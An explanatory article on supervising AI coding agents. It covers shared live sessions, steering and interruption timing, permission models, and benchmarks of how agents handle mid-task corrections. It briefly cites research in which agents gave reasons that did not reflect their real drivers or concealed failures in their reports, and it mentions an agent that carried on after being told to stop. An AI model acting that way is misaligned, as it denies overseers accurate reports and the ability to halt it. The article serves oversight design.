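# Shared Review and Live Steering of AI Agent Sessions

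## Running agents and the people who watch them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It might search files, run a command, edit a document or click through a web page, then use the result to choose its next action. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, and most research on supervising agents concerns coding. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that software engineering accounted for almost half of a sample of nearly a million agent actions on the company's models.

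An agent session is one continuous run of an agent's work, including all its messages, actions and results. Usually one person starts a session and supervises it alone. Some teams now open their sessions to colleagues, who can watch the agent work, leave comments, send it new instructions or stop it. Teams do this partly because a colleague may spot a mistake in time to correct it.

### A session from request to result

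Suppose a developer maintains the software that sends appointment reminders for a dental clinic in London. Since the clocks went forward in March, patients have complained that their reminders arrive an hour late. The developer opens a coding agent and asks it to find the cause, fix it and make sure the tests pass.

The agent replies with a plan: find the code that sets the sending times, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, run all the tests, then correct the reminders already waiting to go out. The developer has set the agent to wait for *plan approval*, which means a person must accept or refuse the whole plan before work starts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a mode for this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing any source files. The developer sees nothing wrong with the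 plan and accepts it.

The agent now makes a series of *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. One call searches the project for the word "reminder" and another opens the matching file. Each result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next call, and this repeats until the task is complete. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle for Claude Code. In the clinic's software, the agent finds that the database stores appointments in London time, while the scheduling code treats them as Greenwich time. The two are the same in winter but differ by an hour in summer. The agent writes a test with an appointment in June, edits the code and runs the tests, which all pass.

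Several thousand reminders are still waiting in the clinic's live database with the old sending times. The agent has written a script to change them. Before the script runs, the developer sees a *permission prompt*, a request to allow or refuse one tool call. The developer allows it, and the agent runs the script, reports that the fault is fixed and stops.

A *turn* is the work an agent does between receiving a person's message and stopping to return control to the person. This session has had two turns, one that ended with the plan and one that ended with the report. The *trace* is the visible record of the session, consisting of the plan, the reasons the agent gave, the tool calls and their results. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a text file on the user's computer so that the user can later resume the session or branch off a copy of it.

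The agent has made a mistake, though. Its edit subtracts an hour from every sending time, whatever the date. That is correct in June, but from the last Sunday in October reminders will go out an hour early. The only new test uses a June date, so it passes. This is a *silent defect*, a mistake that leaves the result looking finished and passes the visible checks. The script has also copied the mistake into the live database for every patient with an appointment after the clocks go back.

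How many permission prompts the developer sees in such a session depends on the settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes as the one for reviewing every action, the developer would have been asked about the edits and the test runs too. Increasingly, the developer would see hardly any prompts, because new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On 22 October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode replaces the prompts with an *automated action check*, in which a second model reads each tool call and blocks the ones it classes as risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Under this default, the second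 model would have decided whether to block the clinic's script, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Four points at which a person can act

The developer had chances to prevent the mistake besides the permission prompt. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and sorted the work of overseeing an agent into four forms, by when it happens. They call the scheme only "a useful organizing device", because their questions asked what people did before, during and after a run.

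**Setting limits beforehand.** A person can decide which actions the agent may take without asking, forbid certain commands, or write a file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. A rule in Claude Code that denies an action blocks it in every mode, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it. Anthropic also warns that detailed instructions from early in a long conversation can be lost when the software condenses the conversation to save space. If the developer had denied the agent all access to the live database, the script could not have run, even if nobody had noticed its error.

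A developer and an agent can agree on a plan by drafting it together, breaking the task into small pieces, or starting from a fragment of code the developer has written. Plan approval is the most formal version and is well suited to catching a wrong approach. The clinic's plan was sound, however, and the error came in with one line of code that carried it out. A developer who had asked at this stage how the agent meant to handle the clock change would probably have prevented the error.

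**Monitoring during the run.** A person can follow the trace as it grows, answer permission prompts, and step in by steering or interrupting the agent. *Steering* means sending a running agent a message that changes what it does next without ending the session. *Interruption* means stopping the agent before it finishes its turn.

**Reviewing afterwards.** Once the agent has stopped, a person can read the changed lines, try out the software by hand, or ask another model for an opinion. A careful reader of the clinic's code might well ask what happens in November. By then, only part of the damage is easy to undo. Claude Code copies each file before the agent edits it and can restore that copy, but it keeps no copies of remote systems such as databases, so someone would have to write a second script to repair the reminders.

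People disagree about whether monitoring an agent during a run is worth the effort when they can review its work afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They argue that a reviewer who sees only the output cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, and that nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so somebody has to judge the actions while the system runs. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Developers commonly give an agent one small job at a time instead and check each result at the end. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this habit explains why the people they interviewed seldom watched their agents work.

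The case for watching an agent while it runs is much stronger when it sends messages, moves money or alters a live database, because a reviewer may otherwise arrive after the harm is done. If the agent only edits files, a late review means some rework.

### What a live catch requires

For a person to catch a mistake during the run, four things have to happen.

1. **The display shows the mistake.** The line that subtracts an hour must be on the screen, or within easy reach, in a form that a reader can understand. The agent's own account of its work is a weak substitute. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. An agent may also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and returns a summary to the first. Anyone who reads only the main conversation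 may then see the summary and miss the steps.

2. **Someone notices it.** This takes attention, since agents produce text faster than people can properly review it. It also takes knowledge. A person who never thinks of the clocks going back can look straight at the faulty line and see nothing odd.

3. **That person acts before the harm is done.** The time available varies enormously within a single session. For the faulty line of code it lasted until the clinic began to use the new version. For the script it lasted as long as the permission prompt stayed open.

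4. **The agent complies.** Pressing a stop key in Claude Code cancels the tool call in progress, and this does not depend on the model's cooperation. A correction in words does depend on it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

These conditions form a chain, so the chance of a live catch is a product:

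P(catch) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(acts in time, if noticed) × P(agent complies, if someone acts)

Suppose, for illustration, that people notice a visible mistake 30% of the time and that the other three conditions each hold 90% of the time. The chance of catching a mistake is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22%. An agent that always complied would raise it only to about 24%, while doubling the rate of noticing would raise it to about 44%. Opening a session to colleagues mainly affects whether people notice a mistake, and perhaps whether they act in time. It does little when the display hides the mistake or the agent ignores the intervention.

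Researchers have mostly tested the conditions separately. In some experiments, they show people a dangerous command and measure whether they notice it, without testing whether it would normally be displayed. In others, they send a correction to a running agent and measure whether it complies, assuming that someone saw the problem. The rates come from different people, tasks and agents, so multiplying them would give at best a rough estimate of how often all the conditions are met.

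Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, built a planning tool and dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once, and had 16 people do matched tasks with and without it. With the tool, participants kept track of their agents more easily and finished more work, but their sense of control and of success in redirecting an agent did not improve significantly. Sixteen people on short tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain, and these were the participants' own impressions. Still, the result fits the view that helping people see what agents are doing does little to help them redirect those agents.

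### Longer runs, and several at once

More people now have agents to supervise. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 59% of respondents to the site's survey used agents at work, up from 31% in the previous year's survey.

Some of those agents work for long stretches without a person. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but that the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The jobs have also grown. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long each request to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, would take an experienced person. In December 2025 about 2% of individual users made at least one request worth eight hours or more of human work,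 and by May 2026 about 26% did. These estimates don't measure how long the agent ran, but a bigger job generally leaves more for a person to check.

One person may also run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more at the same time at some point each week. But in the week before 11 June 2026, roughly two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits and whom the researchers do not regard as typical, nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point that week.

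People who run several agents at once can find it hard to know which one needs them. Before building their dashboard, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers chosen for their experience with parallel sessions. Three sessions at once was the most common number. These developers missed when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and they lost track of which session was working on what.

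## How teams share a running session

Tools for sharing a session differ widely in what colleagues can see and whether they can type. The makers' documentation is the best guide to what each tool allows, but it has no figures on how often colleagues caught a mistake.

Live sharing may still be fairly unusual. A researcher at GitLab, which makes software for development teams, compared 17 agent platforms and sorted what they offered into eight patterns. The patterns in *8 Agentic AI patterns reshaping team collaboration* (2026) include status updates, agents in team chat and role-based access, but not watching a colleague's agent while it works.

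### Live sessions and saved copies

Colleagues in a live shared session see the agent's work as it happens, while a saved copy shows the session as it stood when the owner shared it. By the time they find a mistake in the copy, it may already have caused damage.

Warp makes a terminal, the window where developers type commands, and its users can run agents there. When a user shares a session, Warp uploads it to its servers and creates a link that colleagues can open in the app, in a browser or on a phone. According to Warp's *Agent Session Sharing*, colleagues can then follow the session in real time, including the prompts, the agent's planning steps, its tool calls and the terminal output. The owner can share all of the earlier session, none of it, or only the part after a chosen point. A colleague who joins without the earlier part may never see the plan the agent is following.

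Warp's *Remote Control* describes the same kind of sharing for agents from other companies, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code has a separate feature, also called Remote Control, which Anthropic designed mainly to let one person follow a session from their own phone or another computer. Turning it on for every session doesn't give anyone else access.

Zed, which makes a code editor, began a private beta of a tool called Delta on 12 August 2026. Zed's *Introducing Delta* (2026) describes a shared thread that links the conversation with the agent to the code. Each participant has a copy of the code on their own computer, which Delta keeps up to date. Participants can attach a comment to a line of code, a step in the plan or a passage of the agent's reasoning, and the agent can see exactly what the comment refers to. Zed promises that these comments will follow the code as it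 changes, whereas comments on sites for reviewing finished changes belong to one version of the code and go out of date. Zed also promises to show transcripts and code changes in full, where other tools shorten or hide them. This would make more mistakes visible but give people more to read.

*Qwack* (zfleeman, 2026) describes a small live-sharing tool built on the coding agent OpenCode. One person's machine runs the agent, and a relay server passes messages between that person and the guests. Every guest sees the same output and can send prompts. The developer built it because colleagues who wanted help in the middle of a session had to share a screen or have someone look over their shoulder.

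Cursor is a code editor whose agents run either on the user's computer or in the cloud. On the company's forum, a user asked for live joint sessions in *Shared live agent memory for teammates on the same project*. Cursor replied that sessions on a user's own computer do not sync between people, and suggested two partial substitutes. One is a saved transcript, which Cursor's *Shared transcripts* describes as a read-only copy of the whole conversation, including tool calls and their results. The recipient can continue the conversation in their own editor, but new messages go to their own copy and do not redirect the original agent. The other is a cloud session, which teammates can open and send messages to if an administrator allows it.

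Some tools fall between live sharing and saved copies. In September 2026, colleagues who opened a shared Claude Code cloud session saw its latest state, but Anthropic noted that their view did not update in real time. The page could easily have become outdated as the agent kept working. SpecStory's *Share a session* describes a read-only link that can show new exchanges after the owner has sent it. The owner can hide exchanges, so a reader may miss a step.

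A shared chat from Anthropic's ordinary Claude app shows even less. It includes Claude's final responses but not the raw data its tools returned, so the reader cannot check the answers against that data. Claude Code can also publish a web page about a session and update it as the work continues. Anthropic suggests using such a page to walk a reviewer through a code change. The page is the agent's own account of its work, so it cannot replace the trace.

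### Agents in team chat

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, puts an agent in Slack, a workplace chat service. Someone mentions Claude in a channel and gives it a task, and everyone in the channel can follow the exchange. According to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, anyone there can steer the agent or pick up where somebody else left off. The product is in beta for organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. Anysphere's *Cursor* describes a similar arrangement in Microsoft Teams, where people start a Cursor agent by mentioning it and steer it by replying in the thread. (Anysphere is the company behind Cursor.)

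Sharing an agent's session in chat lets people who would never open a coding tool see its work. Some of them may know things the developers don't, but they may read only the agent's messages and not its tool calls.

GitHub also lets people call its Copilot agent from Microsoft Teams. Its research group is working on Ace, a workspace that people and coding agents use together. Gazit (2026) demonstrated Ace in *Realtime multiplayer, automation, and you!*

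### Who may watch and who may type

The owner of a Warp session can share it with particular people, the whole team or anyone with the link, and every viewer has to sign in. Warp's *Session Sharing*, an older page, says that by default a link works only for email addresses the owner has approved, but Warp's page on Remote Control describes view access as open to anyone with the link. Owners who publish a session through Remote Control may want to check the setting before they send the link.

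On Cursor, a teammate can open someone's cloud session only if they have their own access to the code repository the agent is working on. A reply on the company's forum, in *Unable to share agent conversation with everyone*, adds that the owner must have started the agent under the team's account. In September 2026, Claude Code also checked viewers' repository access by default on Team and Enterprise plans. It did not do so on the individual Pro and Max plans, where any logged-in Claude user could open a session that its owner had made public.

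A check on the repository does not cover everything in a trace, because an agent may have printed customers' records or a password. Cursor removes text that looks like a password or key before it shares a transcript, but warns that it can miss some and tells owners to read the transcript first.

In Warp, a viewer can ask the session's owner for edit access. Once the owner approves, the viewer can run commands in the owner's terminal as well as send messages to the agent. With agents such as Claude Code, the viewer can also approve the commands the agent proposes, so a viewer could answer a permission prompt that the owner has not yet read.

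Cursor lets team administrators decide who may message an agent. Cursor's *Cloud Agents settings* lists three options: only the person who started an agent may message it, any teammate may message any agent, or teammates may message only agents started by a *service account*. A service account belongs to a program or a team rather than to one person.

Only people who may change the code can set GitHub Copilot to work from a Teams thread, but the agent uses what others write in the thread as context. Someone without permission to change the code can therefore still affect what the agent does to it.

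Tools also differ in what happens when two people type at once. Warp lets several people edit and run commands at the same time, each with a visible cursor. Its documentation has no rule for when two people give the agent opposite instructions, so they would have to resolve the conflict themselves. SkyDeck AI, which runs agents on shared remote machines called pods, lets only one person type at a time. SkyDeck AI's *Operate an Agent Together* calls this person the *driver*, and anyone else with permission to type must ask for control.

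| Tool | What colleagues see | Who may type | If two people write at once | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, live session | The trace as it grows, from a point the owner chooses | Anyone to whom the owner gives edit access | Both can type and run commands | Session data, for about a week |
| Cursor, saved transcript | A read-only copy with tool calls and results | Nobody, but a reader can continue a copy | Each works in a separate copy | The transcript, until the owner or an administrator deletes it |
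| Cursor, cloud session | The session, if they can also open the repository | Depends on the team's setting | Both steer the same agent | Actions under the creator's accounts |
| Zed Delta | The conversation and the code, in step | Anyone the owner invites | Comments attach to separate passages | Every edit and conversation |
| SkyDeck AI | The same terminal as the driver | One driver at a time | The second person asks for the keyboard | The workspace, and a record of who is driving |
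| Anthropic's Claude Tag | The exchange in the channel | Anyone in the channel, unless an administrator restricts it | Both steer the same agent | The Slack thread and an audit log |

Records matter most when something goes wrong and the team wants to know who asked for what. Warp's session data expires after about a week. The owner can stop sharing at any time, which cuts off every viewer, but cannot delete one session's data early without deleting the whole Warp account. Claude Tag keeps more records, and administrators can see every task and every network call that the agent made with its own credentials. The code changes it submits link back to the Slack thread that started them.

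### Driver and observers

SkyDeck AI recommends that one person operate the agent while reviewers watch with read-only access and speak up, in chat or aloud if they are in the same room, when it needs steering. The company suggests this for risky work such as database changes, where many companies already require a second person to look. This way, the agent never receives contradictory instructions, and everyone knows who should answer its permission prompts.

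The drawback is a delay, because an observer has to explain the problem and the driver has to understand it and type. Those seconds may matter if the agent is about to change live data. An observer who can only read the session also can't stop the agent when the driver is away. Even a colleague with permission to type depends on the driver to hand over control, although administrators can stop any pod.

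A colleague with that permission can open a separate terminal tab on the same machine to read logs or run tests, checking the agent's work without typing in its terminal. SkyDeck AI also suggests training newcomers by having them watch a shared session before taking control themselves. Experiments would be needed to show whether a second observer notices more than the first.

### Handing over between time zones

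The same pods suit a team spread across time zones. The agent keeps working after the driver disconnects, so a colleague can later open the same pod and take over. If the pod runs Claude Code, the agent's memory and login persist as well. In Cursor, the colleague can continue from a copy of the transcript or, if the administrator allows it, send messages to the original cloud session.

Claude Code's `teleport` command moves a cloud session to a terminal, but it works only for the account that owns the session. Anthropic notes that the terminal session is a separate copy, so new work there does not appear in the original. If Claude Code has condensed the earlier conversation to save space, the copy has only the summary of that part, and the original messages must be read in the cloud session.

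The person taking over a session has to find out what has happened so far, and few people will read a night's worth of trace. In an example from Kurrent, which sells a tool for sharing agent sessions, a newcomer asks the agent for a recap. The agent reports that the previous developer reproduced the fault and ruled out one fix, then continues with another fix. The recap saves a good deal of time, but if the previous developer was wrong to rule out the first fix, the newcomer starts from the same error and has little reason to question it. A few sentences from the outgoing developer about what they are unsure of would probably help more than a longer recap.

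### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent must use an account to read a database or post a comment. When several people direct the agent, the account it uses determines what each of them can make it do.

**The agent can act through the account of whoever started the session.** This needs no extra setup, and Cursor's cloud sessions work this way when teammates send messages. Cursor warns that a teammate could tell the agent to reveal the creator's passwords or use the creator's access, and it advises administrators to treat the setting that allows this like a shared login. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Cloud Agent sessions are shared across users*, one person had the agent create a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program. A second person replied in the same Slack thread and told the agent to add the comment "B was here", which appeared under the first person's name.

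Cursor replied that this was intentional and documented, and that administrators could turn it off. The user also claimed that anyone with the session's web link could send prompts regardless of the setting, which conflicts with Cursor's account of the strictest option. They also pointed out that the person who wrote a request in Slack can delete it after the agent has acted, which leaves the ticket without the message that caused it.

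Service accounts avoid some of this because the agent no longer runs under one employee's identity. Notion, whose workspace software can run Cursor agents, recommends service accounts for agents that belong to a team.

In a Slack channel, Claude Tag acts under its own account instead of a user's. An administrator decides which tools and code it can reach in each private channel, while public channels share one set of permissions. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for the separate account. Agents now keep working long after the person who asked has logged off, and when several people steer an agent, no one person's permissions are always the right ones. The agent is also easy to shut off, since revoking its identity ends its access everywhere.

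The drawback of a shared agent is that people can use it to reach things they could not open themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member with no access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow, and calls this unusual but necessary. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), by Tenable, a security company that works with Anthropic, concludes that channel membership has become part of access control. In most Slack workspaces, anyone can join a public channel and gain whatever access the agent has there. Tenable advises companies to keep sensitive connections in private channels and to review channel membership along with the agent's access. Companies can also use roles to limit who may direct Claude.

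Anthropic says that no personal credentials are involved, so a shared channel can never give access to someone's private documents. But Tenable found that, for services such as Google Drive, the agent reuses the login of the administrator who made the connection. An administrator who connects a personal account might therefore expose more than they intend.

**The agent can use the account of whoever is typing.** PromptQL's *User-authorized Multiplayer AI* argues for this arrangement, which PromptQL's own product uses. The agent has no credentials of its own. Each time someone directs it, it can read and change only what that person could, and the log records who that person was. PromptQL's main objection to giving the agent its own account is the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more powerful program to act for them. PromptQL argues that unattended jobs don't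 require a separate account either, because the agent can use the permissions of whoever scheduled them.

This is the safest of the three for access, but if a colleague with fewer rights takes over a shared session halfway through a task, the agent may be unable to finish it. The agent may also need to ask one member of a group for access. Microsoft (2026) describes how an agent in a Teams channel can do this by messaging that person privately.

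In direct messages, Claude Tag uses the account of the person typing. For channels, Anthropic plans an additional check that would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allow it. This would close the gap Tenable describes, but Claude would also refuse some requests that now succeed.

When several people steer a session, using the creator's account seems the worst choice, because it gives colleagues access they wouldn't otherwise have and records their actions under the creator's name. The choice between the agent's own account and the account of whoever is typing is closer. There is a good case for giving an agent its own narrowly limited account when it works overnight for a whole team, while the typist's account suits a session in which people are present and have different access rights.

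### A migration with one driver and two observers

In the dental clinic example, the company that maintains the software decides to store every appointment in Greenwich time to end the trouble with clock changes. This requires a *migration*, a bulk change to the contents or structure of a database. The developer runs it one morning in February, using Claude Code in a shared terminal like SkyDeck AI's. A database administrator and a support worker who takes the clinic's calls are watching, and all three are on a video call.

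| Person | Sees | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (driver) | The shared terminal | Steer or stop the agent, answer permission prompts, hand over the keyboard |
| Database administrator (observer, may type on request) | The same terminal | Check the database in a separate tab, ask for the keyboard |
| Support worker (observer, read-only) | The same terminal | Speak on the call |

The agent backs up the appointments and writes a script to convert them from London to Greenwich time. It tries the script on 20 of them, prints the results, and asks permission to convert all 6,200 future appointments in the live database. Claude Code keeps a permission prompt open until somebody answers it, so the conversion doesn't start yet.

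The developer is about to accept when the support worker notices an appointment at eight in the morning on 9 June and says that the clinic doesn't open until nine. In a separate tab, the database administrator looks up the appointment and finds that it came from an online booking page, added in December, that already saves its times in Greenwich time. The agent's script treats every time in the database as London time, so it would have moved every online booking for the summer an hour earlier. The developer refuses the request and tells the agent to leave the online bookings alone.

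None of the three could easily have done this alone. The support worker knew the opening hours but couldn't query the database, and the administrator could query it but hadn't noticed anything odd. They were also lucky with the sample, because if all 20 appointments had come from the telephone, nothing on the screen would have looked wrong. And if an automated action check had replaced the permission prompt, the script might have finished before the support worker spoke.

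Other tools would have changed what the observers could do. With a saved transcript, both would have read about the script after it ran. In a Warp session with edit access, the administrator could have approved the script themselves before the support worker spoke up. In a Slack channel, the support worker could have told the agent directly.

The choice of account matters if somebody else takes over, for example when the developer has to leave and the administrator continues the work. If the agent uses the developer's login, the database will record the administrator's changes under the developer's name. If the agent has its own account in a shared channel, the log will show the agent's name, and the support worker could have it alter a database they aren't allowed to change. If the agent uses the account of whoever is typing, the administrator can finish the migration but the support worker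 can't run it, which is probably what the company wants.

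## How a person redirects an agent mid-task

The developer in the clinic's migration could intervene easily because the agent was waiting at a permission prompt and hadn't started the conversion. In the command-line version of Copilot, a person who refuses such a request can add a comment on what to do instead, which GitHub counts as a form of steering. But an agent is often already acting when someone spots a problem, and then the outcome depends on how quickly the intervention takes effect.

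### When the model reads a message

The model receives new input only when the software around it sends the next request, which happens after the running tool calls return their results. A person's message has to be included in that request, so an agent can't respond to it while waiting for a command to finish.

GitHub's instructions for developers who build on Copilot describe the path of a steering message:

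1. The software puts the message in a queue while the agent works.
2. Any tool call the agent has already committed to runs to its end.
3. Before the next request to the model, the software adds the message to the conversation as a new message from the user.
4. The model replies to the conversation as it now stands, and may change course.
5. If the turn ends before step 3, the message goes to the front of the ordinary queue and starts the next turn.

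GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* gives the same rule for Copilot's cloud agent, which acts on a steering message after it finishes its current tool call.

An ordinary queued message waits until the whole turn is over. That works for an extra request, such as updating the documentation too, but a correction may arrive after the agent has built much more on top of the mistake.

Tools differ in whether a message sent mid-task steers the current turn or waits in a queue until the turn ends. Claude Code passes a message on as soon as the running tool calls finish. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* says that its agent steers by default and that users can move a queued message into the current turn. Copilot's toolkit for developers queues messages unless the developer chooses otherwise. According to a company reply in *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*, Cursor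 holds queued messages until the turn ends, and a different key sends them at once. One user of OpenAI's Codex app reported in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow* that a message sent with "Steer" took effect only after the turn had finished.

It is therefore worth checking that a correction has arrived. Claude Code helps by showing messages in grey until the agent starts responding to them. According to the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people message through chat apps, a message saved in the transcript may not have reached the model.

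OpenClaw's *Steering queue* also covers several people writing at once. If four people send messages during one tool call, the model by default receives all four in order of arrival before its next step. A second setting holds the messages until the run ends and then combines them. Under a third, the software aborts the run and starts on the newest message, whoever sent it. GitHub advises against sending several steering messages in quick succession because they can make the agent's work worse, so a group would do better to agree on one message first.

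### Stopping the agent or taking over

In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts the turn and then sends any queued messages. In Copilot's command-line version, pressing Esc while messages are queued clears them and lets the agent continue. GitHub recommends Ctrl+C for stopping everything at once. Someone used to Claude Code could easily press Esc in a colleague's Copilot session and wrongly believe they had stopped the agent.

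Even a proper stop may not end the command that is running. Joshi (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* on a desktop program Joshi had built for running agents. In all three tries, the program immediately reported a 30-second command as aborted, but the command kept running and had its full effect. This was one developer's test of one program, and other tools may do better. In a documented case that looks similar, the Claude Code key that sends a message immediately also moves a running shell command into the background, where it continues while the agent reads the message. Anthropic provides Esc for interrupting.

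Typing "stop" is only steering, so it waits like any other message. In at least one incident, the agent carried on.

A person can also take over the browser or keyboard. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants did this when the agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or repeated a useless action. They often did a few steps themselves to get the task moving again.

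A person who takes over may introduce a mistake, and the agent may leave it there. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests this with coding agents. When the agent reaches the relevant code, a simulated user makes a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the task and sends a message about it. Across nine models, the average share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent left the conflicting code untouched. *SWE-Touch* reports that only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held up well. Teams therefore shouldn't count on an agent to catch a colleague's error. The benchmark doesn't show how agents respond to good edits, because all of its edits were wrong by design.

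Finally, a person can end the session. For Copilot's cloud agent, this keeps any changes the agent has already pushed to the shared repository. The rest are probably lost, since the agent works in a temporary environment.

| Way of stepping in | When it takes effect | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | After the turn ends | Everything the agent did in that turn |
| Steering message | After the current tool call | The effects of that call and all earlier work |
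| Interruption | Almost at once, if the stop reaches the command | Half-finished changes, and perhaps a command still running |
| Taking over | As soon as the person acts | A page or file that has changed since the agent last read it |
| Ending the session | As for an interruption | Work already saved elsewhere |

### What a person can undo

Claude Code saves a *checkpoint*, a record of the files and the conversation, each time the user sends a prompt. The user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic notes that restoring files undoes only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, so it won't bring back a file the agent deleted with a shell command. It usually won't undo edits by subagents either.

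Copilot's command-line version takes a snapshot of the whole workspace before each prompt, so it can also reverse the effects of shell commands in the workspace. But restoring a snapshot removes everything done since, including people's own edits and new files, so one person could wipe out a colleague's work in a shared workspace. The snapshots also skip files over 10 MB, and Copilot saves none for a step that changed more than 500 files, so a very large mistake may be impossible to roll back.

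Neither method can recall an email or restore a live database.

### A deletion that takes thirty seconds

Suppose the dental clinic keeps scanned consent forms in online storage, and the agent is deleting those of patients who left more than ten years ago. It selects forms by signature date, so the list includes forms from patients who still come in every six months. The settings let the agent run the delete command without asking for approval. The command deletes 9,000 forms one after another, at 300 a second.

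| Seconds | What happens | Forms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The command starts | 0 |
| 8 | The support worker recognises a current patient's name and speaks up | 2,400 |
| 12 | The developer could press the stop key now | 3,600 |
| 20 | The developer could finish typing a steering message now | 6,000 |
| 30 | The command ends | 9,000 |
| 31 | The agent reads the steering message, if there is one | 9,000 |

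Even a clear steering message saves no forms, because the agent reads it only after the last form is deleted. Pressing the stop key saves 5,400 forms if the stop reaches the command. If the agent had instead sent the storage service a single request to delete the whole folder, the deletion might have finished within a second, before anybody could react.

A database can treat a deletion as a *transaction*, a set of changes that takes effect only when all of them are complete. If the developer cancels the transaction at second 12, every row survives. To recover the consent forms, though, the clinic would need a backup. The dependable way to prevent such a deletion is to stop it before it starts, with a permission prompt or a rule that denies the command.

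### Testing what agents do with a new message

Even if the message arrives in time, the agent may not do the right thing. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called InterruptBench to test this. It starts from 165 tasks that people had already checked for an earlier benchmark, set on working copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, the shop's management pages and a map.

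For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an altered first request and a later message that restored the original meaning. The messages came in three kinds:

- **Addition:** the first request leaves something out, and the message supplies it.
- **Revision:** the first request contains an error, and the message corrects it.
- **Retraction:** the first request has an unnecessary condition, and the message removes it.

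The researchers required every message to sound natural and to be essential for a correct answer, and they reviewed all of them by hand. To time the interruption, they first let the agent work through the altered request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The message always arrived between actions, as a steering message does.

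They tested six models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that ended correctly after one message of each kind and, in a separate test, after three mixed messages.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 41 | 39 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 38 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 26 | 30 | 21 |
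| Qwen3 | 27 | 26 | 28 | 24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 | 18 | 19 | 14 |

Without the message, Opus ended correctly on about 13% of the addition tasks, 2% of the revision tasks and 30% of the retraction tasks. So the messages made a large difference, although quite a few of the retractions can't have been as essential as the researchers intended.

Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. Success rose for about ten actions after the message and then levelled off. In the addition tasks, the message hardly changed the number of actions, but it made the models write more, especially Haiku, whose output rose by 44% on average. The largest increases came in runs that failed with or without the message. In the revision tasks, Opus needed about 12 actions instead of 16, presumably because it no longer spent time on a mistaken request.

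In the most instructive failure, the agent was using a map to compare walking and driving times to a university when it received a message to start from a place called Randyland instead. It left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route.

In the test with several messages, the initial requests had missing, wrong and superfluous details all at once. Opus's success rate was 5% with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied something the task needed, so these results don't show that agents benefit from frequent interruption. Zou and colleagues note that DeepSeek did slightly worse with three messages than with two and suggest that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is one task out of 165.

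They also varied the timing and concluded that smaller models cope worse with late messages, but the evidence is shaky. In their results, Haiku and DeepSeek have identical scores on every website at three of the four times tested, which looks like a copying error.

A more basic limitation is that no agent received the full, correct request at the start, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the interruption rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Opus might have reached little more than 55% even with that request.

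The simulation leaves out much of what happens in a real session. The simulated user's message is always correct, arrives at the planned moment, and changes the user's own request. A person watching a real session often has to correct the agent's mistakes instead, and may describe the problem badly or be wrong about it.

### Newer models

SWE-Interact, a coding benchmark from Scale Labs, comes closer to the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. A simulated user starts with vague instructions and then adds feedback, revisions and new constraints. The best models solved roughly half of the tasks in a single turn but only a quarter when working with the simulated user. The tests included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the problem isn't confined to the older models in InterruptBench. But some of the drop may come from having to draw the requirements out of the user rather than from handling changes.

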